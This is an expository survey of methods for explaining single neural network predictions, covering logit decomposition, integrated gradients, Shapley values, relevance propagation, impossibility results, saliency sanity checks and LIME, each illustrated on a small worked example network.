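# Complete, human-readable explanations of a neural network's individual predictions from its own components

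## What a complete explanation of one prediction must contain

A complete explanation of a neural network's prediction names the parts of the network that produced one output on one input, and states how strongly each part pushed that output up or down. A person should be able to read the whole explanation and check it against the network. The explanations people usually see, such as a heat map over a photograph or a chatbot's description of its own reasoning, don't have to match the arithmetic inside the network. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have drawn up several lists of what a proper explanation needs. These lists overlap a good deal, though the same word sometimes means different things in different lists.

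### Networks, activations and logits

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit (or neuron) in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed after training while activations change with every input, so an explanation of one prediction has to cover both.

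Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum:

r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

Here r_0 is the vector for the token itself, a_i is the output of the attention block in layer i, and m_i is the output of that layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention block consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. An MLP works on each position separately and contains ordinary neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the token's raw score, which a final step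 converts into a probability. If one token's logit is one unit, or nat, higher than another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit very nearly splits into one term per component. The split is inexact only because a rescaling step just before the final multiplication depends on everything in the stream, and it becomes exact if an analyst holds the scale at its value on the prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) split the logit this way for models of three to four billion parameters that learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt. On each prompt, the contributions of all heads and MLPs summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit. Their explanation rests instead on experiments in which they changed parts of the network and observed the effect on the answer.

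An explanation of one logit on one prompt is local, whereas a global explanation describes how the network behaves over a whole class of inputs. A local explanation can attribute the prediction to inputs, by assigning a number to each word or pixel, or to components, by assigning a number to each neuron, attention head or other internal part.

### A network small enough to explain

Take a network with two inputs, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), and this output:

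output = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1)

The network has two hidden units. One computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is active only when both inputs are 1, so "both present" is a fair label for it. The other computes ReLU(x1) and has the label "first present".

| Input (x1, x2) | Contribution of "both present" | Contribution of "first present" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
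| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit's activation and its contribution to the output are different quantities. At (1, 1), both units have an activation of 1, but "both present" adds 2 to the output and "first present" subtracts 1. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the image classifier ResNet-50, in which a highly active unit can reduce the output.

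The two contributions sum to the output. They also let us predict what happens when we ablate "both present", which here means setting its activation to zero. The output should fall by 2, and it does, from 1 to −1.

The breakdown does not explain why "both present" was active. Melander and colleagues treat a unit's contribution as the product of the unit's sensitivity to the input and its effect on the output, and the +2 describes only the effect on the output. The unit's total, x1 + x2 − 1, rises above zero only when both inputs are 1, so removing either input removes the whole +2. Crediting each input with the full amount would count it twice, and splitting it between them requires a rule that the network does not provide.

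### Five demands

The most explicit list of requirements comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which built a language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy the list, so they are hardly neutral judges of where to set the bar. Their definition concerns whole models and the way developers train them, but its five conditions carry over to a single explanation:

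1. The units take part in the computation that produces the output.
2. Their strengths predict the effects of interventions. A reader works out from the explanation how far the logit should move, then runs the altered network, and the two figures agree within a stated tolerance.
3. The interventions are ones the network can meaningfully respond to, because its training covered such altered states.
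4. The labels accurately describe what the units encode.
5. Coverage is high. The named units carry at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues call these nativeness, agreement, validity, interpretation and coverage. Nativeness rules out the popular shortcut of training a separate classifier to detect a concept in a network's activations, because the classifier can succeed even if the network never uses the information that the classifier detects.

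In the small network, a hidden unit's contribution exactly matches the effect of removing it, because nothing happens between the hidden units and the output. In a deep network, the two can differ greatly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They identified the attention heads that copy the correct name into the output and ablated all of them at once. The correct name's logit lead over the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Subtracting the copying heads' original contributions would have given a much larger fall.

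The small network also shows why validity matters. Setting "both present" to zero at (1, 1) puts the hidden units in the state they have at (1, 0). Setting "first present" to zero while "both present" stays at 1 creates a combination that no input of zeros and ones can produce. The formula still returns a sensible 2, but the later layers of a large network would receive activations unlike any in training, and the result might reflect only how they handle unfamiliar activations. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results, so they substituted each head's average output on similar sentences.

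A label can mislead the reader even when every number in the explanation is correct. The label "both present" is accurate when the inputs are 0 or 1, but the unit also has an activation of 1 at (2, 0), where the second input is absent. Madsen and colleagues describe a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Its strength could correctly predict the effect of every intervention, but the label would still hide the unit's connection to gender.

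Stating coverage as a percentage requires a convention about signs. Suppose an explanation of the output at (1, 1) names only "both present", which contributes +2, and leaves out the remaining −1. The output is 1, so the explanation covers 200% of the net output, or two-thirds of the total size of the contributions if their signs are ignored.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users by warning them off bad answers, but none would accurately describe the computation. Nativeness, agreement and validity together are a more exact version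 of the paper's faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also called for a graded standard, which they thought could apply to single inputs, to replace a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. The tolerance and the coverage threshold provide one, but someone has to choose the numbers, and a loose enough tolerance would accept almost any explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that people's judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify. The first warning complicates the demand for accurate labels, because labels exist for people to read. One way to address this is to ask people to predict from a label when its unit will be active, then check their predictions against the network. Asking them whether the label sounds reasonable would measure only plausibility.

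*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) evaluates its explanations by interpretability, sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness, which correspond roughly to accurate labels, high coverage and agreement with interventions. Nativeness is not one of its criteria, and could not be with this method, because the explanations use features that belong to a second network. This network, a transcoder, is trained to imitate the language model's MLPs through a small number of active features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms so that the imitation's output on a given prompt exactly equals the original's, but they acknowledge that the two may reach that output by different mechanisms. On a strict reading, their explanations therefore don't meet the demand for native units, and the intervention tests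 have to make up for this.

None of these lists requires an explanation to go back to the input. The breakdown of the small network at (1, 1) meets all five demands if the only unit ablated is "both present", but it does not explain why that unit was active. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, and they do not claim that a person could understand the entire model. An explanation of a transformer has a similar gap when the analyst holds attention patterns fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Their method traces what information moved between token positions but does not explain why the model moved it.

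### Why a full printout is not enough

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that revealing all of a network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. For the small network, this explanation fits on one line and is easy to read. But ResNet has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one image, so a reader who checked one operation per second would need more than 300 years.

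A printout of every calculation behind a prediction meets most of these demands but has no labels. It includes every unit that takes part and accounts for the whole prediction, and a patient reader could redo the arithmetic to find the effect of any intervention. To add labels, someone has to group the numbers into larger units that words can describe and omit the small numbers, which starts to reduce accuracy and coverage.

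Ameisen and colleagues measured how much influence is lost when an explanation is shortened. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they drew a graph of the features that influenced the answer and pruned it to different sizes. By their measure, the graph captured 0.87 of the influence on the output with 236 entries, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. So a list already too long for most readers omits about an eighth of the influence, and one that fits on a page omits about 40%. Better pruning might keep more of the influence in a list of the same length, but part of the difficulty lies in the networks themselves. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, no single head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so an answer with a logit of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

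Gilpin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a method along the whole curve from its most readable output to its most complete. They also consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust when users cannot understand what the simplification leaves out. Reporting the remainder partly guards against this, since it at least gives the size of the omission.

### Three meanings of "completeness"

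Gilpin and colleagues use "complete" in roughly its everyday sense. In the technical literature, the word has three narrower meanings, and an explanation can satisfy one but not another.

In work on attribution, completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) states this as an axiom. "Summation property" is a less misleading name, because it is easy to make attributions add up. For example, one could split the small network's output of 1 into a half for each unit. The sum would be correct, but the split would imply that ablating "both present" lowers the output by a half, when it actually lowers it by 2. One could also name no units and count the whole output as remainder. Madsen and colleagues use the term "residual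 domination" for a milder case, in which the remainder accounts for most of the prediction and the sum is exact but practically vacuous.

Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness" to mean a kind of coverage. Error nodes in their graphs represent activity that the features don't reproduce, and these nodes have no label or traced cause. The completeness score reflects how much of the influence comes from features rather than error nodes. Because this score gives partial credit, they also report a stricter one, the replacement score. One example graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Both scores use the absolute values of influences, which settles the ambiguity about percentages by convention.

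A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour, and circuit researchers call it complete if it leaves out nothing important. Wang and colleagues introduced this idea by imagining a model with two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one can show that it produces the answer alone, but has still missed half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, over many choices of components, and requiring the two to keep behaving alike. Later work often uses a simpler check, which is to delete the whole circuit and see whether performance collapses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adopts this check, and *Query Circuits* (2025) applies it to circuits for individual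 prompts to test whether the circuit was necessary.

Papers define completeness differently, which can confuse readers. Arora and colleagues define it as the performance that remains after the circuit is removed, so a perfect circuit scores 0, while a perfect graph would score 1 on Anthropic's measure. A few pages later, they also use the word for attribution totals that stay constant from layer to layer, a version of the summation property.

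It is debatable whether an explanation of a single prediction should include backup components. The backup heads in GPT-2 small do not normally copy the name into the output, so a description of what happened on one sentence could omit them and lose little. But they are needed to predict what would happen if the usual heads were removed, so the requirement that strengths predict the effects of interventions favors including them.

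## Attributions that add up to the output

The small network does not determine how to split the +2 from "both present" between the two inputs. Attribution methods supply a rule for the split, and many of them have the summation property. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation are among the best known, and each reaches the exact sum in a different way.

### Integrated gradients

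The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes slightly. In a linear model, an input's value times its gradient is its contribution to the output. In a neural network this product can mislead, because the output may already have levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the product is zero even though x caused the rise.

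Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who wrote the paper, avoid this by collecting gradients along a route. They choose a baseline x′, draw a straight line from it to the actual input x, and average the gradient along the line:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The average gradient is a rate, so multiplying it by the change in input i gives the amount of output change attributed to that input. These amounts add up to F(x) − F(x′) because each small step along the line changes the output by a sum of one term per input, and the steps together cover the whole difference.

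For the small network at (1, 1), integrated gradients averages each input's gradient as both inputs rise together from the baseline (0, 0). "Both present" becomes active halfway, so the gradient for x2 is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second, an average of 1. The gradient for x1 is lower by 1 throughout because x1 also feeds "first present", so its average is 0. The attributions are therefore 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, which add up to the output of 1.

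A different path would also give an exact sum but would split it differently. If x1 rises before x2, x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Later papers derived the same method from other axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that this agreement strengthens the case for integrated gradients, but points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

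### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution method SHAP on them. The procedure switches inputs from absent to present one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

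S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The factor in front is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the small network's two inputs can change to their actual values in two orders. If x1 changes first, the output falls by 1, and changing x2 then raises it by 2. If x2 changes first, the output stays the same, and changing x1 then raises it by 1. The average effects are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, the same as with integrated gradients. In each order, the effects add up to the full difference between the baseline output and the actual output, so the averages do too.

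Attributions computed from a single order would also satisfy the summation property. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes Saabas values, an older method for decision trees that sums exactly without averaging over all orders. This method violates consistency, the condition that an input's attribution should not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine consistency with an exact sum and zero attribution for absent inputs.

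The attributions are unique only once someone has defined what it means for an input to be missing. SHAP averages the network's output over the values that the missing inputs might have taken. If the four possible inputs to the small network are equally likely, the average output is 0 and SHAP gives x1 = 1/4 and x2 = 3/4. Real inputs are usually correlated, so the user must also choose whether to average over values that fit the inputs still present or to ignore the correlation.

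Even with the same baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half the credit because neither can raise the minimum alone. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between these results somewhat subjective. As *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes, Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs when inputs are switched on and off, whereas integrated gradients depends on the gradients along that one line.

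### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network's own units. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as a stock of relevance and hand it down layer by layer. Their conservation rule requires every layer to hold the same total:

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (inputs)

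In the basic version, each unit k passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

R_i = Σ_k [ a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk ] × R_k

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight on its connection to unit k. If the denominator is not zero, the fractions for each unit k add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same.

In the small network at (1, 1), "both present" starts with a relevance of +2 and "first present" with −1. The two inputs contributed equally to "both present", so each receives 1 from it. Input x1 also receives the −1 from "first present", so the result is again x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

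Other rules also conserve relevance. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) uses the z⁺ rule, which distributes relevance only along positive contributions. Under this rule, "both present" receives all of the output of 1 and passes half to each input, while "first present" receives no relevance.

Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation doesn't determine a unique attribution or guarantee a meaningful one. As an example, they divide a linear classifier's score among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The attributions add up to the score, but every input appears to support the prediction, including those that counted against it.

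Relevance also depends on how a network computes its output. Suppose the small network had four more units, which together added ReLU(x1 + 1) − ReLU(x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). For inputs of zero or more, these terms cancel, so no prediction changes. Yet the basic rule now gives x1 a relevance of 1 and x2 a relevance of 0, because it assigns the effect of the constants inside the new units to the inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats this dependence as a defect, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that attributions with this dependence may carry information about the architecture. An explanation of a network's components should differ between two networks that work differently, but it is hard to see why four units that cancel out should reverse the credit between the inputs.

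### One output, several exact divisions

Changing only the baseline can reverse the credit in the same way. If the baseline is (0, 1), only x1 changes on the way to (1, 1). "Both present" is active along the whole path, so the gradient for x1 is 2 − 1 = 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign a credit of 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

| Method, for the output at (1, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
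| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, average over all four inputs | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule, four cancelling units added | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, z⁺ rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |

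*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero. Both (0, 0) and (0, 1) give an output of exactly zero, so this advice gives no reason to choose one over the other.

The summation property is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are inputs, so even with two inputs, infinitely many sets of attributions satisfy it. It does give the attributions a scale, so that an attribution of 0.3 means 0.3 units of output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* defends it on roughly these grounds, as the axiom that gives magnitudes and signs their meaning.

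Gradient times input fails the constraint because its attributions add up to 3 rather than 1. But they match the effects of removing one input at a time, since the output falls by 1 without x1 and by 2 without x2. This match does not hold for networks in general. It holds here because the output is linear between (1, 1) and each point with one input removed. Still, no two attributions that sum to 1 could match both effects.

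### Complete and linear methods cannot be relied on for local questions

Someone whose loan application has failed may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can answer questions of this kind, about how the output behaves near one input. Their theorem rests on four premises:

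1. The method is complete: it has the summation property, measured from the average output over the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
3. The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question covers.
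4. The possible models include ones that combine any local behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these premises, no test that uses only the attribution can distinguish two local behaviours more reliably than guessing. The test's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, the total for a coin toss. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet the first two premises.

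The proof relies on the freedom to alter a model far from the input. Take models with a single input x, the baseline 0 and the actual value 2. The sum has only one term, so a complete method must assign x the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Now compare these two functions:

A(x) = x/2

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Functions A and B are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so x gets an attribution of 1 in each. But at x = 2, A is rising and B is falling. If x were income, the same attribution would go with opposite advice about whether to raise it. Conversely, one can alter a function near the baseline to give x any attribution without changing the function's behaviour near x = 2.

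The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it does not show that attributions mislead on every network. They give the right answer for a linear model. Knowing how a network was trained might also rule out the models on which they mislead, although Bilodeau and colleagues show that limiting how steep the function can be is not enough. They also consider an average case, the functions ax^n − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, evaluated at x = 1. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In their experiments on trained networks, attributions also mostly performed close to guessing.

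In a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient reliably distinguishes models that respond to an input from models that do not. Complete and linear methods can fail even at this narrow task, because the model's behaviour at a distant baseline affects their attributions.

### A saliency map has one number too few

A saliency map assigns one number to each input, such as each pixel of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that such a map cannot in general satisfy two reasonable requirements at once.

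The first requirement, weak dependence, is based on how a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions. Within each region the output is a linear function, w·x + b, so the map should depend only on w and b and stay the same throughout the region. The second requirement is completeness in a broad sense, which means that some fixed rule must recover the output from the map and the input. The rule can be to add up the map's entries, but it doesn't have to be. In another version, the rule can also use a baseline input and must recover the difference between the two outputs.

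With D inputs, the linear function in a region has D + 1 numbers, D weights and one constant, but the map has only D. Some two different functions must therefore have the same map. Their outputs differ somewhere in the region, but the recovery rule would return the same output for both. (This assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights. Otherwise, one could store D + 1 numbers in D by interleaving their digits.) The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

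Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the consequence with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when neither input exceeds 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both do. From the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three points, but x2 gets the larger attribution at the first point and x1 gets it only at the last.

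Their solution is to attribute part of the output to the constants. For any ReLU network, the output equals the inputs times their gradients plus the constants times their gradients. In the small network, the inputs contribute 1 and 2, and the −1 inside "both present" contributes −2, which brings the total to the correct 1. This longer list meets both demands, but it has an entry for every constant in the network. Srinivas and Fleuret also condense it into a single image, and they acknowledge that this image is again a saliency map with the old limitation.

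### Replies

The baseline reversal looks less like a contradiction once we state the question behind each baseline. The baseline (0, 1) measures what x1 added given that x2 was present, which is 1, and (1, 0) measures what x2 added given x1, which is 2. We need a convention for sharing credit only with (0, 0), where both inputs change. Stating the question and choosing a baseline to fit it removes much of the arbitrariness, provided that the network can handle the baseline; some developers train a special mask token to stand for a missing word. The theorem about local questions still applies. In the income example, the baseline was clear and the attribution correctly gave the difference between 0 and 2, but it didn't show what would happen just above 2.

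Anyone asking for an attribution should also specify whether the question is about the network or the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, integrated gradients and relevance propagation for crediting "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose x1 contains a signal plus noise and x2 contains only the same noise, so a network computes x1 − x2 to recover the signal. An explanation of the network's computation must include x2, even though it would be a mistake to credit x2 when explaining which inputs are related to the signal.

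Bilodeau and colleagues recommend measuring the quantity of interest directly, for example by running the network on many nearby values of an input to see whether the output responds. Let L be the limit on how steeply the output can change, δ the width of the range, and ε the smallest change that matters. Then n random trials never give a false positive, and they detect a real response with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n. For a 1% change in output over a 5% range, with L = 1, five trials give a probability above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000. Direct measurement therefore suits a short list of specific questions better than a search through every pixel.

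More recent work has mostly extended the negative results. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions that could have produced the prediction to a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny change near one point can produce any gradient there without altering the rest of the function. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Whether an explanation is informative thus depends heavily on what the reader already knows about the model. This suggests that a developer could make explanations informative by disclosing that the function is simple or smooth, or by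 certifying that the explanation holds across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. The analysis covers only explanations of the input-output function, not accounts of a network's internal mechanism.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking and doesn't mean that attributions add up to the output. The proof assumes that several models can fit the data about equally well while relying on different inputs. The result therefore matters most to people who retrain their models or draw conclusions about the data, and less to someone explaining a single prediction of a fixed network.

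Another response is to attribute the output to groups of inputs as well as single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the small network, measured from (0, 0), a grouped attribution would give +2 to the pair {x1, x2}, −1 to x1 alone and 0 to x2 alone. The +2 and −1 are also the contributions of the two hidden units, so the +2 no longer has to be split between x1 and x2. However, a network with n inputs has 2^n − 1 possible groups, and someone still has to decide which to report.

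## Why input attributions can misdescribe the computation

We could check the attributions for the small network because its whole formula fits on one line. For a large trained network, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers look for indirect signs that an attribution is wrong. They found most of these signs between 2017 and 2022, in image classifiers and small text classifiers that are now dated. Some of the problems persist in work on language models.

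### Maps that barely depend on the network

Saliency maps often convince people because they outline the object in the photograph, but an edge detector, a simple tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the object without using a trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether the maps change when the network loses what it learned.

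"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested attribution methods on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The experiment replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation did not change, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures.

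Integrated gradients fell in between. After several stages of randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. When the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies gradients by the pixels' differences from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise. Someone who looks only at absolute values could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a working network's map.

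In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the correct answers in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

Two replies dispute how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the result. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even a method that works properly may well highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, each image placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation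 highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task but both photographs for a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to tell existing methods apart.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with another one, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image and measured how far the prediction score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, which reverses their order in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal:

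- The usual measure of similarity between two maps is close to its lowest when the maps are unrelated noise, so a noisy method scores well whether or not it is informative.
- Random weights in the upper layers leave much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the output depend on it. In the classifier ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer carry so much of the signal that the logits before and after randomising that layer remain correlated.

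A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check. Guided backpropagation still fails on ordinary photographs, because a user could not tell from its maps whether the network had been trained. The problem seems to come mainly from altering the gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested without modified gradients was sensitive to randomisation.

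### Inputs unlike any in training

Binder and colleagues admit that their test has a weakness, because an image with blurred patches is no longer a normal photograph. SHAP has the same problem whenever it must compute the network's output with some inputs missing.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet test image with the average colour. This lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because they were unlike the images it was trained on. An attribution method that removes pixels without retraining the network measures partly this effect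 and partly the importance of the pixels.

Hooker and colleagues turned the procedure into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained five new networks, and recorded how far accuracy fell. A good ranking should cause a steep fall. On three datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge filter. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better. Both compute attributions on 15 noisy copies of the image, then take the variance (VarGrad) or the average square (SmoothGrad-Squared).

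These rankings are less secure than the contrast between 0.5% and 63.53%. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions describe the original network's predictions, not the retrained network's. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network extra clues. If a map traces the outline of a bird, deleting its highest-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap that a new network can learn to recognise. Random deletion leaves no such clue, which may partly explain why it beat the gradient maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark persistently favours blurry maps.

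Deleting a word from a prompt can also produce text unlike anything in a language model's training data. Madsen and colleagues avoid this in Steerling-8B by replacing the word with a mask token that the model saw in training. The share of masked tokens in its training varied from none to all, so a prompt with a few masked words resembles its training data. Ordinary language models learn only to predict the next token and have no trained way to represent a missing word, so this method does not help with them.

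### Explaining a stand-in model

LIME, one of the most widely used attribution methods, does not look inside the network at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. It chooses the linear model g that minimises

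Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, x′ is an altered copy of the input, and π(x′) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs with a non-zero coefficient. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The coefficients describe g exactly, but they describe the network only as well as g matches it. Take the small network from earlier, 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1), and let the copies be its four possible inputs, with equal weights and no penalty. The best linear fit is then x2 − 1/2. At (1, 1) the fit gives 0.5, but the network outputs 1. The fit also gives x1 a coefficient of 0, even though setting x1 to 0 would change the network's output from 1 to 0. If we instead draw the copies from a tiny neighbourhood of (1, 1), where the network is linear, the fit is perfect and the coefficients are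 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. The explanation therefore depends on how widely we sample, and the network does not determine the right width.

LIME is explicitly an approximation, and a user can check how well its linear model fits. In experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that it helped people choose between classifiers and identify why one was untrustworthy. This is evidence that LIME is useful, but an explanation can be useful without describing the network's steps. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty introduced by fitting LIME's linear model.

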